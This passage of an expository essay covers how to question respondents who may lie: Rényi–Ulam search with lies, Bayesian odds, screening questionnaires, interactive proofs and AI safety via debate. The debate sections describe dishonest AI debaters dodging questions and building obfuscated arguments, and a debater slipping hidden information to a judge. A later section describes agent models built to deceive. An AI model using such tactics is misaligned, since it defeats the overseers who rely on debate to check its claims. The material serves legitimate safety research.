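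This no longer works when answers may be false. *On the Logic of Interrogative Inquiry* (1988) already lets the source give a false answer when a question is answerable but no true answer is available. To handle such answers, Hintikka lets the inquirer "bracket", or temporarily set aside, an answer she doubts. She must also bracket any later answers that depend on it and everything she has deduced from them. If the detective brackets "I stayed to the end", she must also bracket "I walked home at about ten". She can restore both if she later finds that the alarm record came from another cinema.

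Hintikka lets the inquirer's strategy determine which answers to bracket, and he admits that studying uncertain answers is enormously complicated. Başkent objects that the inquirer has no way to choose. If she knew which answers were false, she would already know much of what she was trying to find out. She could keep whichever answers allow her to win the game, but Başkent rejects this because a player must settle on a strategy before the game starts. That reply seems too strong, because a strategy can specify in advance what to do after every possible series of answers, such as bracketing the earlier of two conflicting answers. Keeping the convenient answers is a bad rule for a different reason, which is that a detective who wants a conviction could use it to build a case against almost anybody.

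Başkent proposes keeping the conflicting answers and changing the logic. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. A detective who recorded both "he stayed to the end" and "he did not stay to the end" could validly deduce that any given person took the laptop. Başkent blocks this deduction by using a logic with a third truth value, for statements that are both true and false. The detective can then keep the conflict on record as information, since it may be part of the respondent's strategy.

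This logic also blocks reasoning by elimination, which is a large part of detective work. Suppose a detective establishes that the suspect was either in the cinema or in the office, and then that he wasn't in the cinema. She can't conclude that he was in the office, because "he was in the cinema" might be both true and false. The logic also doesn't help her work out which of two conflicting answers was the lie.

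### The Rényi–Ulam game

Mathematicians have got around the bracketing problem, but only by assuming a limit on the number of lies. In 1961 Alfréd Rényi described a guessing game in which a certain percentage of the answers are wrong. Stanisław Ulam later asked how many yes-no questions it takes to find a number between one and a million if the person answering may lie once or twice. *Searching games with errors* (Pelc, 2002) surveys the results. Researchers still study the problem, and *Noisy (Binary) Searching* (Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, 2025) uses the same range of numbers in its introduction.

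In the standard version, the respondent secretly chooses one of n items. The questioner asks q questions of the form "Is it in this set?", and the respondent may lie in up to k answers. Both players know n, q and k. The questioner wins by naming the item at the end.

A simple count gives a minimum number of questions. The questioner's strategy can take earlier answers into account, but once that strategy and the secret item x are fixed, the respondent's answers depend only on which questions he lies about. C(q,i) is the number of ways he can choose i of the q questions to lie about.

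For a given item, two different choices of which questions to lie on always produce different series of answers. Up to the first question on which the choices differ, the questioner has heard the same answers, so she asks the same question. The answerer tells the truth in one case and lies in the other, which gives one "yes" and one "no". With q questions and at most k lies, each item can therefore produce C(q,0) + C(q,1) + … + C(q,k) different series of answers.

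If the questioner is certain to win, no series can come from two different items, because she couldn't tell which of them he had chosen. There are n items and only 2^q possible series of q yes-no answers, so

n × [C(q,0) + C(q,1) + … + C(q,k)] ≤ 2^q

The mathematician Elwyn Berlekamp proved this bound in a slightly different way. For a million items, the smallest values of q that satisfy it are as follows.

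| Most lies (k) | Questions (q) | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,000,000 | 1,048,576 |
| 1 | 25 | 26,000,000 | 33,554,432 |
| 2 | 29 | 436,000,000 | 536,870,912 |
| 3 | 33 | 6,018,000,000 | 8,589,934,592 |

With one lie and 24 questions, the left side is 25,000,000 and the right side is only 16,777,216, so 24 questions can't be enough. Pelc found a strategy that always succeeds with 25, which the bound alone doesn't guarantee, and other mathematicians did the same for 29 and 33. The bound is sometimes too low. With four items and two lies, it gives seven questions, but the questioner needs eight.

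An obvious way to deal with one lie is to ask each of the 20 original questions twice, and a third time if the answers differ, which can take 41 questions. The better strategy spreads the checking over the whole game. The questioner first asks whether the number is in the lower half-million. If the answer is "yes", she keeps both halves as possibilities, but records that the lower 500,000 numbers fit the answer and the upper 500,000 would make it a lie.

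With 24 questions left, each number in the first group could still produce 25 series of answers, because he could lie in any of the 24 or in none. Each number in the second group could produce only one, since he would have used up his lie. That makes 500,000 × 25 + 500,000 = 13,000,000 series, half the original 26,000,000. Her next question should include half of each group, so that either answer halves the total again. Later in the game the groups have odd sizes, and choosing the best question becomes much harder.

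The questioner rules out a number only when it would make two answers lies, so she never has to decide which answer to set aside. When one number is left, she can check the answers to see whether he lied, and where. Başkent's objection doesn't apply here, because the limit on lies determines when she can rule out a number.

Allowing for more lies adds surprisingly few questions. Pelc reports that for a million items and up to k lies, where k is at least nine, the questioner needs 3k + 26 questions, so each extra lie adds three. She needs even fewer if the respondent can lie only when he says "no", like a suspect who may deny something falsely but never admits to something he didn't do. When the number of items is a power of two, allowing for one such lie takes one or two questions fewer than the bound for an ordinary lie. Some innocent people do confess, so this assumption isn't safe in police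 interrogations.

The questioner also doesn't always need to hear each answer before she chooses the next question. For any fixed number of lies, if the number of items is a large enough power of two, she can send one list of questions, read the answers and then send a second list, without needing more questions than if she chose them one at a time. Sending a single list can take more questions. With 21 items and one lie, she needs nine if she submits them all at once and eight if she can adapt.

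### When the limit on lies disappears

A fixed limit on lies becomes less realistic as an interview gets longer. If the respondent may lie in some fraction of his answers, the questioner can still find the item efficiently as long as that fraction is below a third. If it is a third or more and there are at least five items, no strategy is guaranteed to find the item. She can still narrow the search to a small set whose size doesn't grow with the number of items, as long as he lies in less than half of his answers.

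If the answerer may lie as often as he likes, k equals q, and the sum in the bound counts all 2^q possible choices of which answers are lies. The condition becomes n × 2^q ≤ 2^q, which holds only when n is 1. Any item could have produced any series of answers, so the questioner can't rule out any of them, however many questions she asks.

What defeats her is uncertainty about when he lies. If she knew that he lied every time, she could reverse each answer and need only the usual 20 questions. Rényi also studied a respondent who lies at random, with a fixed probability p for each answer, and found that for large n the number of randomly chosen questions needed is roughly

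log₂ n / (1 − H(p)), where H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

H(p) measures how unpredictable the lies are. For a million items, the formula gives about 38 questions if he lies 10% of the time and nearly 700 if he lies 40% of the time. At 50%, H(p) is 1 and the denominator is zero, because his answers are no better than coin tosses.

This theory developed alongside the theory of error-correcting codes, which let a receiver recover a message from a weak or noisy signal. A spacecraft with a weak transmitter corresponds to the respondent, and the base on Earth to the questioner. The theory also fits faulty laboratory tests. Pelc says that it is hard to find a practical case with deliberate lies, apart from an enemy interfering with communications in wartime. Engineers can measure a noisy transmitter's typical error rate, but a suspect hasn't agreed to any limit on his lies. Repeating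 a question works in the game because each repeated lie uses up part of the respondent's allowance, whereas a suspect can repeat a false alibi as often as he is asked.

### From one failed answer to a probability

The detective usually can't assume a limit on how often the suspect will lie, but she may have some idea of how liars and honest people tend to answer a particular question. She also wants to know whether the suspect is deceptive at all, which the Rényi–Ulam game isn't designed to determine. Likelihood ratios and base rates are the right tools for this.

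In the earlier contradiction test, 60% of careless liars and 10% of honest respondents failed, a likelihood ratio of 6. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds:

odds of deception after the answer = odds before × likelihood ratio

With a base rate of 20%, the odds start at 0.25, and one failed question raises them to 1.5, or 60%, as before. A second, independent failure raises the odds to 9, or 90%.

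If only 1% of respondents are deceptive, as might be true when a company questions all its staff about one theft, the odds of deception start at 1 to 99. The same two failures raise the probability that a respondent is deceptive to about 6% after the first and 27% after the second, so most people who fail both questions are honest.

| | Base rate 20% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive among 10,000 people | 2,000 | 100 |
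| Deceptive people who fail one question | 1,200 | 60 |
| Honest people who fail one question | 800 | 990 |
| Deceptive people who fail both | 720 | 36 |
| Honest people who fail both | 80 | 99 |

The questions are equally good in both columns. The second column is worse only because it includes many more honest people who can make mistakes.

More questions would help, but requiring a failure on every one lets more liars escape. If the probability that someone is lying starts at 1%, it takes five failures in a row to push it above 95%. A liar who fails each question 60% of the time fails all five less than 8% of the time, so a company that waited for five failures would miss more than nine liars in ten. It would do better to combine passes and failures. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 40/90, or about 0.44, because 40% of liars and 90% of honest people pass. With a base rate of 20%, one failure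 and one pass leave the probability at 40%.

This assumes that the questions are independent, meaning that once we know whether somebody is honest, the result of one question doesn't help predict the result of the next. That is often false in an interrogation. An honest man who has confused Monday with Tuesday will get the fire alarm wrong, and probably the weather too. Suppose that half of the honest people who fail the first question also fail the second, while liars still fail it 60% of the time. The second failure then has a ratio of only 1.2 and raises the probability from 60% to 64%, instead of to 90%. The detective should therefore follow a failed question with one that an honest person with the same confusion would pass.

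She also has to consider how often a question produces a useful answer. Suppose that 12% of liars and 1% of honest people fail another question. A failure on it has a ratio of 12, twice that of the original question. But if 200 out of 1,000 people are liars, the new question catches only 24 of them and wrongly implicates 8 honest people, while the original catches 120 and wrongly implicates 80. Which one she should ask depends on how bad it is to accuse an honest person compared with missing a liar, which Bayes' rule doesn't determine.

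### Questionnaires that are hard to fake

A likelihood ratio can change because it depends on how people answer. Once liars learn that the detective asks about the end of the film, they look it up. More of them pass, so the ratio for a failure falls. A questioner who reuses the same questions therefore needs ones that remain difficult after respondents have had time to think.

In *Complex Questionnaires* (2014), the economists Glazer and Rubinstein model this problem as screening applicants. A principal wants to accept applicants with certain profiles and reject the rest. He can't check what they tell him, so he writes a list of yes-no questions and accepts only certain combinations of answers. Some applicants are honest and automatically tell the truth. The others, called manipulators, ignore their real profiles and try to give any combination that will get them accepted. The principal's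 first priority is to judge every honest applicant correctly, and his second is to make manipulators fail as often as possible.

A manipulator who knew which combinations of answers were acceptable would use one, leaving the principal "helpless". Glazer and Rubinstein therefore assume that he knows only some patterns in the accepted answers. Someone of rank 0 can notice that everyone accepted answered "no" to question 5. Someone of rank 1 can also notice that everyone accepted who answered "no" to question 1 answered "yes" to question 3. In general, someone of rank d notices when the answers to d questions determine the answer to another. He then picks at random from the combinations that fit the patterns he noticed.

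In their example, a principal wants scholars interested in at least two of three subjects: law, economics and history. If he asks about each subject directly, four of the eight possible combinations of answers are acceptable, namely the three with two "yes" answers and the one with three. A rank-0 manipulator sees no pattern and succeeds half the time. A rank-1 manipulator notices that, to be accepted, anyone who says "no" to one subject must say "yes" to the other two, so he always succeeds.

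The principal can ask about three books instead. *Sex and Reason* is by a scholar of law and economics, *The Book Club Murder* by one of law and history, and *Which Road to the Past?* by an economic historian. In the example, applicants know a book exactly when they are interested in both of its subjects. An honest applicant interested in all three subjects says "yes" three times, and one interested in two says "yes" once. An honest applicant who should be rejected says "no" to every book, so no honest applicant says "yes" exactly twice.

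Four of the eight combinations are still acceptable, but the answer to one question no longer determines the answer to any other. The rank-1 manipulator again succeeds half the time. A rank-2 manipulator still always succeeds, because any two answers determine the third.

The principal can reduce the rank-1 manipulator's chances further with four more questions, each asking indirectly whether the applicant has one particular acceptable profile. A "yes" to any of these fixes all the other answers, so a manipulator who says "yes" to one can work out the rest and succeed. But he doesn't realise that he has to say "yes" to one, so he may instead say "no" to all four and answer the book questions in any of eight ways, all of which fail. He therefore chooses among twelve combinations, only four of which are acceptable, and his chance of success falls to a third.

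Longer questionnaires aren't always better. In another example, adding a fourth question raises a rank-1 manipulator's chance of success from 3/4 to 4/5 because it splits one acceptable combination into two. Extra questions help only if they add more wrong combinations that look right to him.

Glazer and Rubinstein's main result is that the principal can make a manipulator of any fixed rank as unlikely to succeed as he likes if there are enough acceptable profiles. The number of questions with no visible pattern can grow exponentially with the number of profiles, and each new question doubles the number of combinations of answers the manipulator must choose from. With ten acceptable profiles and 20 such questions, he would have at most 10 chances in 1,048,576. The result fails if his rank grows as well, because a manipulator of rank n − 1 can always succeed when there are n acceptable profiles.

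These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the manipulator can't copy an accepted application or infer the principal's purpose from the questions. The scheme would fail if a friend gave him her accepted answers. A well-read applicant who recognised the three books might also guess what they had in common, and would then know which scholar to impersonate. The prepared minister exploited the same weakness in the examination game, since both respondents only need to answer as some other suitable person would.

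The model also leaves out honest mistakes. The principal accepts only exact combinations, so a qualified applicant who forgets one book may be rejected. If honest applicants have a 2% chance of error on each question, about a third of them will make at least one mistake in a list of 20. A long questionnaire might therefore screen out most manipulators and still be a poor test. The principal could tolerate a few errors, but each additional error he allows increases the number of accepted combinations that a manipulator might guess.

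In an earlier paper (2012), Glazer and Rubinstein had the principal announce the conditions an applicant must satisfy instead of hiding them. The liar knows the conditions, but he uses a limited procedure to search for a better story, starting from his true profile. The principal tries to choose conditions that this procedure can satisfy from profiles he wants to accept but not from those he wants to reject. In both papers, a liar who could reason without limits would get through.

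### Verdict games

Unlike an applicant filling in a questionnaire, a suspect can respond to the questioner's next move. In *Conversation Games and a Strategic View of the Turing Test*, Aryan (2025) tries to bring open conversation into game theory. A conversation game is a multi-stage game in which each action is something a player says. Players may have private information, which they use to choose their words, and their payoffs depend on what happens after the conversation.

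A verdict game is a conversation game with two players and a judge. In each round, player X adds text to the transcript and player Y replies, each up to a maximum length. The judge then reads the whole transcript and either gives one of two verdicts or tells the players to continue. The game ends with a verdict or after a fixed number of rounds. The judge follows a fixed rule and has no interests of its own, so Aryan calls it non-strategic. Each player's payoff depends on the verdict and on the players' private types, such as whether the suspect is guilty.

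In Aryan's version of interrogation, X is the interrogator and Y the suspect. The judge represents an impartial observer, because an interrogation has to convince not only the interrogator but also a court.

| | Verdict "not guilty" | Verdict "guilty" | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogator, innocent suspect | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Interrogator, guilty suspect | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Suspect, innocent or guilty | 1 | −1 | 1 |

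The interrogator wants a correct verdict, while the suspect wants to avoid conviction whether or not he is guilty. Aryan's text swaps the labels of the two verdicts, but the payoffs make sense only with the labels as given here. Aryan treats the Turing test as the same game, with a human in place of the innocent suspect and a machine in place of the guilty one.

Aryan proposes to solve the interrogation game with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player does as well as possible given the other's strategy and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. Nobody can compute one for real conversation because a person could say too many things, so Aryan suggests restricting players to broad strategies, such as pressing for details or trying to draw out contradictions.

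But we can see one problem with the equilibrium without a computer. The guilty and innocent suspects have the same payoffs, and the rules let them say the same things, so the guilty suspect can copy whatever way of answering gives the innocent one the best chance of avoiding conviction. The interrogator doesn't know which of them she is facing, so she can't treat them differently. In equilibrium both are equally likely to be convicted, and a guilty verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1.

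Real interrogations can do better because guilty and innocent people have different answers available to them, which is why a bluff about a fire alarm can work. To represent this, the game would need a rule that prevents the guilty suspect from giving some answers or penalizes him for giving them, or a limit on his reasoning like the one in Glazer and Rubinstein's model.

Aryan's simulation is set in a courtroom rather than an interrogation. A late-2024 version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4o played the prosecutor, the defence and the judge in a fictional case about a journalist and her former boyfriend. The evidence included fingerprints, a torn jacket and witnesses who had seen him. A naive prosecutor asked the first question the model produced. A strategic prosecutor simulated ten short continuations of the conversation and asked the question that seemed most likely to convince the judge.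 In 100 trials each, the strategic prosecutor won 64% and the naive one won 27%.

The difference is far too large to be chance, and it is a strikingly large gain from looking only one step ahead. However, the same model played both the prosecutor and the judge, so the prosecutor could predict the judge's reactions unusually well. Aryan also told the judge to look for guilt in vague answers about the witnesses, and told the defence to conceal guilt with plausible denials, evasions or misleading statements.

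More importantly for detection, the prosecutor in this game gets the same reward for a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and every defendant in the trials was guilty. If the naive prosecutor would convict 10% of innocent defendants and the strategic one 24%, a conviction would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 in both cases, and the better questions would have produced more convictions without making any of them more reliable.

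## Questioning a party that knows more than the questioner

The guilty suspect in Aryan's game does well because he can say anything an innocent suspect can say. In the 1980s, computer scientists found ways of questioning that take this option away, even from a respondent vastly cleverer than the questioner. Their methods apply to mathematical claims, and AI safety researchers have since tried to extend them to claims in ordinary language.

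In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power makes a claim. A verifier, who has only an ordinary computer and a coin to toss, questions him about it. The proof must meet two conditions. If the claim is true, an honest prover can almost always convince the verifier (completeness). If it is false, no prover can convince her except with a small probability (soundness). She doesn't have to trust the prover or guess what he is thinking. She also doesn't have to allow for honest mistakes, because his unlimited computing power lets him know when his claim is false.

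### Are these two graphs the same?

Two graphs count as the same if renaming the dots of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are the same by listing the new names, and the verifier can check each line. Showing that they differ is harder, since 20 dots can be renamed in about 2.4 quintillion ways, too many for the prover to go through with the verifier. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that an interactive proof can establish that two graphs differ, although nobody knew of an efficient ordinary proof.

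Suppose one graph is a ring of six dots and the other is two separate triangles. Both have six dots and six lines, and every dot has two lines, so simple counting doesn't separate them. You can see the difference at a glance, but imagine graphs so large that the verifier can't. She proceeds as follows:

1. She tosses a coin in secret to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She renames its dots at random and shows the prover the result.
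3. She asks him which graph she started from.

If the graphs differ, he can compare her scrambled version with each original and always answer correctly. If they are really the same, the scrambled version is equally likely to have come from either, so he can only guess how the coin landed, however much computing he does. His chance of guessing correctly in all 20 rounds is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million.

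The verifier doesn't know whether the graphs differ, but she knows the right answer to every question because she tossed the coin. A lying prover can't tell which answer is right. The detective's invented fire alarm worked in a similar way, but the detective has few such bluffs, while the verifier can keep producing new questions. An honest prover always answers correctly, so one wrong answer proves the claim false, and 20 right answers have a likelihood ratio of over a million in favour of the claim. Even if only one such claim in a hundred were true, the odds that a claim that passed all 20 questions was true would be about 10,600 to 1.

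If the prover could see the coin, he would pass every time. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed in 1986 that other protocols can prove the same claims with coins the prover can see, but he still mustn't be able to predict the tosses. Without randomness, he could work out all the questions in advance and hand over a written list of answers. The lecture notes *Lecture 17* point out that a verifier who makes no random choices can check only the kinds of claim that have short written proofs.

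### Making one lie lead to another

Babai, Fortnow and Lund's *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* (1991) describes another kind of questioning, in which a false answer forces the prover to give more false answers until the verifier can check one herself.

In a small example, the prover claims that the values of h(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy add up to 10 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. The correct total is 0 + 2 + 1 + 6 = 9.

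- The verifier asks him to add up the two cases for y and give the result as a formula in x. The true formula is 7x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 9. He needs values that add up to 10, so he offers 8x + 1.
- She picks a random value for x, say 5. His formula gives 41 where the true one gives 36, so he is now committed to the false claim that h(5, 0) + h(5, 1) = 41.
- She asks for h(5, y) as a formula in y. The true formula is 16y + 10. He needs values that add up to 41, so he offers 21y + 10.
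- She picks 7 for y. His formula gives 157, but she works out h(5, 7) herself and gets 122.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so he escapes detection only if she happens to pick a crossing point. If she chooses from 1,000 numbers each time, his chance of escaping detection is at most 2 in 1,000. With four cases she could just do the sum herself, but with 20 variables there are 1,048,576 cases, and the questioning still takes only 20 rounds.

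Many claims that don't look like sums can be rewritten as sums, including the claim that no combination of settings satisfies a given set of rules. Building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow and others, Adi Shamir showed that a verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them would take an extremely long time.

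### Two respondents in separate rooms

In *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (1988), Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues added a second prover. The two provers can plan together for as long as they like, but once the questioning starts they can't exchange messages or see each other's questions from the verifier. Ben-Or and colleagues compare them to two suspects who have worked hard on a joint alibi and then face an interrogator in separate rooms. The interrogator can check their answers against each other, and they can't anticipate her random questions.

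Babai and colleagues describe a simple way to do this. Suppose the man with the cinema alibi says he went with a friend. The detective asks him 100 questions, picks one of them at random and asks the friend only that one. The man can adjust each answer to fit the questions he has already heard. The friend doesn't know what else she asked, so his answer can depend only on what they agreed beforehand, as if she were looking up one entry in a written record.

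If the man departs from that record even once, there is at least a 1% chance that she picked the question where he did so. This is a weak test, but she can repeat it. If he has to improvise at least one answer each time, the pair will pass all 500 repetitions less than 1% of the time. This holds even if they talk between repetitions, because each repetition has at least a 1% chance of catching them, whatever happened before.

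Separating the pair only makes them stick to a fixed story. If the story is false but complete, both can recite it, just as the prepared minister could answer every question consistently. The mathematical protocols avoid this problem by adding checks that almost no fixed set of false answers can pass.

Babai and colleagues proved that, with these checks, two provers can convince a verifier of any claim that has a proof of up to exponential length, and no others, even though she could never read such a proof. These claims form the class NEXP, which contains PSPACE and, as far as anyone knows, is much larger. NEXP includes some claims that no fast algorithm could settle. Ben-Or and colleagues showed that two provers can prove anything a larger group can.

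### From proofs to AI debate

AI systems increasingly produce work that people can't check in full. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a way to supervise such systems. Two AI systems make short statements defending different answers to a question, and a human judge picks the winner. The researchers hoped that training each system to win would also train it to tell the truth, because its opponent would point out its lies.

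*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system writes a long piece of code, and another claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The two systems trace their disagreement to a single step, and then to which version of a software library is in use. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

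In theory, debate can settle the same PSPACE problems as questioning a single prover, if the judge is a fast algorithm and the debaters have unlimited computing power. In late 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people, one of whom argued for a wrong answer. The questions were physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when an ice cube with a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after ten minutes. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* (2020) that free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the discussion away from their weak points.

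Barnes and colleagues then made the debaters choose one disputed claim at a time and argue only about that. This exposed a problem with ambiguity. In one of their examples, a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, two of them "between 5 and 10". There are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. If "between" includes 5, there are two primes in the range, but he has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, there is only one. Whichever part of the argument his opponent attacks, he can choose the meaning that defends it. The suspected heretic did the same with "the Roman Church".

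Their solution was to let a debater cross-examine an earlier copy of its opponent. The copy knows only what had happened by the time it made the statement, so it doesn't know which part of the argument has since come under attack. If the debater asks whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5, the copy can't tell which answer is safe. If it answers consistently, the debater can attack whichever part of the argument that answer makes false. If its answers vary, the debater can quote two that conflict.

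The copy therefore does the same job as the friend in the other room. In the idealised version, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues suggested teams of two, with one member of each team waiting outside, but they hadn't tested this. Cross-examination seemed to them to help in practice, though they based this on several worked examples rather than a controlled comparison of accuracy. They also suspected it could make training unstable, because a debater gains by being unpredictable to its opponent while still agreeing with its own copies.

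### When neither side can find the flaw

Cross-examination helps when the respondent is hiding something he knows. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano described a problem they called obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument containing a few false steps that neither debater can find.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but not which one. Whichever claim he challenges, his opponent splits that range in two and repeats the argument. It doesn't help to ask an earlier copy of the opponent where the factors are, because the copy doesn't know either.

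Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate, since the honest debater might convince the judge that factors are hard to find, so the lack of a known factor proves little. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for all of the physics questions they had been studying, and saw no general way to tell them from honest ones. Honest arguments can also have dozens of steps, any of which might be wrong. In the examples they give, the debaters' largest disagreement about a single step was between 96% and nearly 100% confidence. If a conclusion needs 30 independent steps, 96% confidence in each gives only 29% confidence in the conclusion, so a judge who can't tell 96% from 100% won't know whether to accept it.

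Earlier researchers concluded that if debaters have limited computing power, we can trust only arguments that are short enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids this limit by having the debaters write out the whole argument, so that an honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation. This gives up much of the benefit of debate, which was that nobody had to spell out every step.

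### Making the prover find the error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed another solution in 2025. It uses two AI systems, a prover called Alice and an estimator called Bob. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice picks a sub-claim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that sub-claim down further. Bob then gives probabilities for the new pieces. Alice gains if the new probabilities imply that his earlier one was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if they imply the opposite. In the final round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

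Suppose Alice's argument has ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Under the earlier rules, Bob would have to pick the false part and would usually get it wrong. Now he can say that he is certain one of the parts is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. He can therefore reject her conclusion without finding the flaw. If Alice picks a part at random, it will probably be true, but Bob's estimate will be only ten percentage points too low. If she hides the flaw the same way one level down, his error there is at most about one point, so she gains very little.

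They proved that Bob can hold off a dishonest Alice on average, even when her argument is obfuscated, using computing power comparable to hers. This depends on each step having few sub-claims, because their upper limit on the size of Bob's strategy includes the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per step. The factor is 64 for two sub-claims but over a billion for ten, so they treat q as a small constant.

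An honest Alice needs an argument that doesn't depend too heavily on any few of its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this has a ρ of 4. An argument with ten steps that must all hold has a ρ of 10, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to a 10% doubt about the conclusion. The protocol guarantees an honest Alice a larger reward when ρ is lower. If she can find only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true. This rule may be sensible for training AI systems, but it would be harsh on a witness whose true account happens to depend on one small detail.

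An early version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly, and a version dated July 2026 corrects the definition. These guarantees are mathematical and don't show how well people or language models would play the roles. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that even when the verdict is correct, a debater with several winning answers can choose among them to give the judge information about something else.

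### What ordinary interrogations lack

The claim "these two graphs differ" has an exact meaning, so the prover can't reinterpret it halfway through. A suspect who says he was "at the cinema" can later explain that he meant the foyer. A detective can ask him what he means, but she can't ask a copy of him from ten minutes earlier.

She also can't produce a million unpredictable questions whose answers she already knows. Most suspects expect her to ask when they arrived and who was with them. The closest she can usually get to the secret coin is to hold back a piece of evidence, and she may have only one or two pieces.

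Separating two suspects is easier, but the detective can undo the separation by what she says. In the theory, neither prover can see what the verifier asks the other. If the detective tells one suspect, "Your friend has told us about the taxi," he learns part of his friend's story and can change his own to match.

Even if she avoids this, she has to allow for honest people forgetting things, which honest provers never do. Suppose two friends who really did go to the cinema together disagree about 10% of the details, such as who bought the tickets. If she asks both the same 20 questions and their disagreements are independent from one question to the next, they will contradict each other at least once about 88% of the time. So, unlike the verifier, she can't treat one mismatch as proof of a lie.

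## Programmed agents that deceive and interrogate

A programmer who writes both sides of an interrogation can read what the respondent believed and wanted when it chose its answer, so she can tell whether it meant to mislead, which the detective can't do when two friends contradict each other about the cinema. Ştefan Sarkadi, a computer scientist at King's College London, gave this as a reason to study deception with programmed agents. In *Deception*, Sarkadi (2018) imagines someone who hates tea but drinks it every day in front of a friend so that the friend will think he likes it. Each cup the friend saw would make the friend surer of the wrong conclusion.

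In these programs, a belief is a sentence in the agent's database, and a desire is a state of affairs the agent tries to bring about. An agent can also hold beliefs about another agent's beliefs, which gives it a simple theory of mind.

### Asserting p to get q

Sarkadi's 2018 model has two agents, the Deceiver and the Interrogator. The Deceiver wants the Interrogator to believe a statement, q. It knows that another statement, p, is false, and that the Interrogator believes "if p, then q". So it asserts p and lets the Interrogator conclude q.

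A car dealer might do this with an unsafe BMW. Here p is "this BMW is safe" and q is "I should buy it". The buyer already believes that she should buy the car if it is safe, so the dealer only has to lie about safety.

The two halves of this exchange come from Information Manipulation Theory 2, which the communication researcher Steven McCornack and colleagues published in 2014. A speaker picks the piece of information that will convey the whole message (*pars pro toto*, the part for the whole), and the listener works out the whole message from that piece (*totum ex parte*, the whole from the part). The dealer needs a theory of mind for the first half, because p is useful only if the buyer believes p → q, whereas telling a lie doesn't require knowing what the listener will infer from it.

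Sarkadi also points out that a Deceiver can succeed by telling the truth. If the Interrogator thinks the Deceiver is a liar and believes the opposite of whatever it says, a true answer will mislead the Interrogator.

In 2018, Alison Panisson, Sarkadi and colleagues programmed a car-dealer agent that could lie, bullshit or deceive. The agent worked with complete certainty, so it did not account for the possibility that the buyer would disbelieve it or that it was wrong about what she would conclude.

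### Trust, skill and confidence

*Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) added that uncertainty, drawing on David Buller and Judee Burgoon's Interpersonal Deception Theory (1996). According to the theory, deceiving takes mental effort, or cognitive load, and a deceiver under heavy load leaks clues. Skilled communicators handle the load better and leak less.

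The two theories differ on cognitive load. Sarkadi's later review, *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), notes that under Information Manipulation Theory 2, lying and telling the truth involve the same cognitive load. The 2019 model doesn't depend on which theory is right about this, because it uses only trust and skill from the older theory and leaves cognitive load for future work.

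The agents start out as follows. (The paper calls them Donald and Ivan.)

| | Deceiver | Interrogator |
|---|---|---|
| Believes | p → q, but p and q are both false | p → q |
| Wants | The Interrogator to believe q | To find out whether p is true |
| Believes about the other | It believes p → q | It knows whether p is true |
| Can do | Answer "p" or "not p" | Ask about p |

Three algorithms then run the conversation.

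1. **Simulate ToM.** The Deceiver adds a possible answer to its list of the Interrogator's beliefs and checks whether q follows. This assumes that the Interrogator will believe the answer.
2. **Pars Pro Toto.** The Deceiver tries each answer in the simulation until it finds one that leads to q. It then estimates its chance of success and gives that answer only if the chance reaches a threshold. Otherwise it picks at random from the answers that don't lead to q. With only two possible answers, that leaves the truth.
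3. **Totum Ex Parte.** The Interrogator asks about p. If its trust in the Deceiver reaches a threshold, it believes the answer. If not, it believes the opposite. It then draws whatever conclusion follows.

The Deceiver estimates its chance of success, θ, by multiplying three numbers:

P(θ) = P(α) × P(β) × P(γ)

Here α is the Interrogator's trust, β is the Deceiver's skill at reading that trust, and γ is the Deceiver's confidence in its picture of the Interrogator's beliefs. A reckless Deceiver lies if the result is at least 0.25, and a cautious one lies only if it is at least 0.75. A credulous Interrogator believes an answer if its trust is at least 0.25, and a sceptical one only if its trust is at least 0.75.

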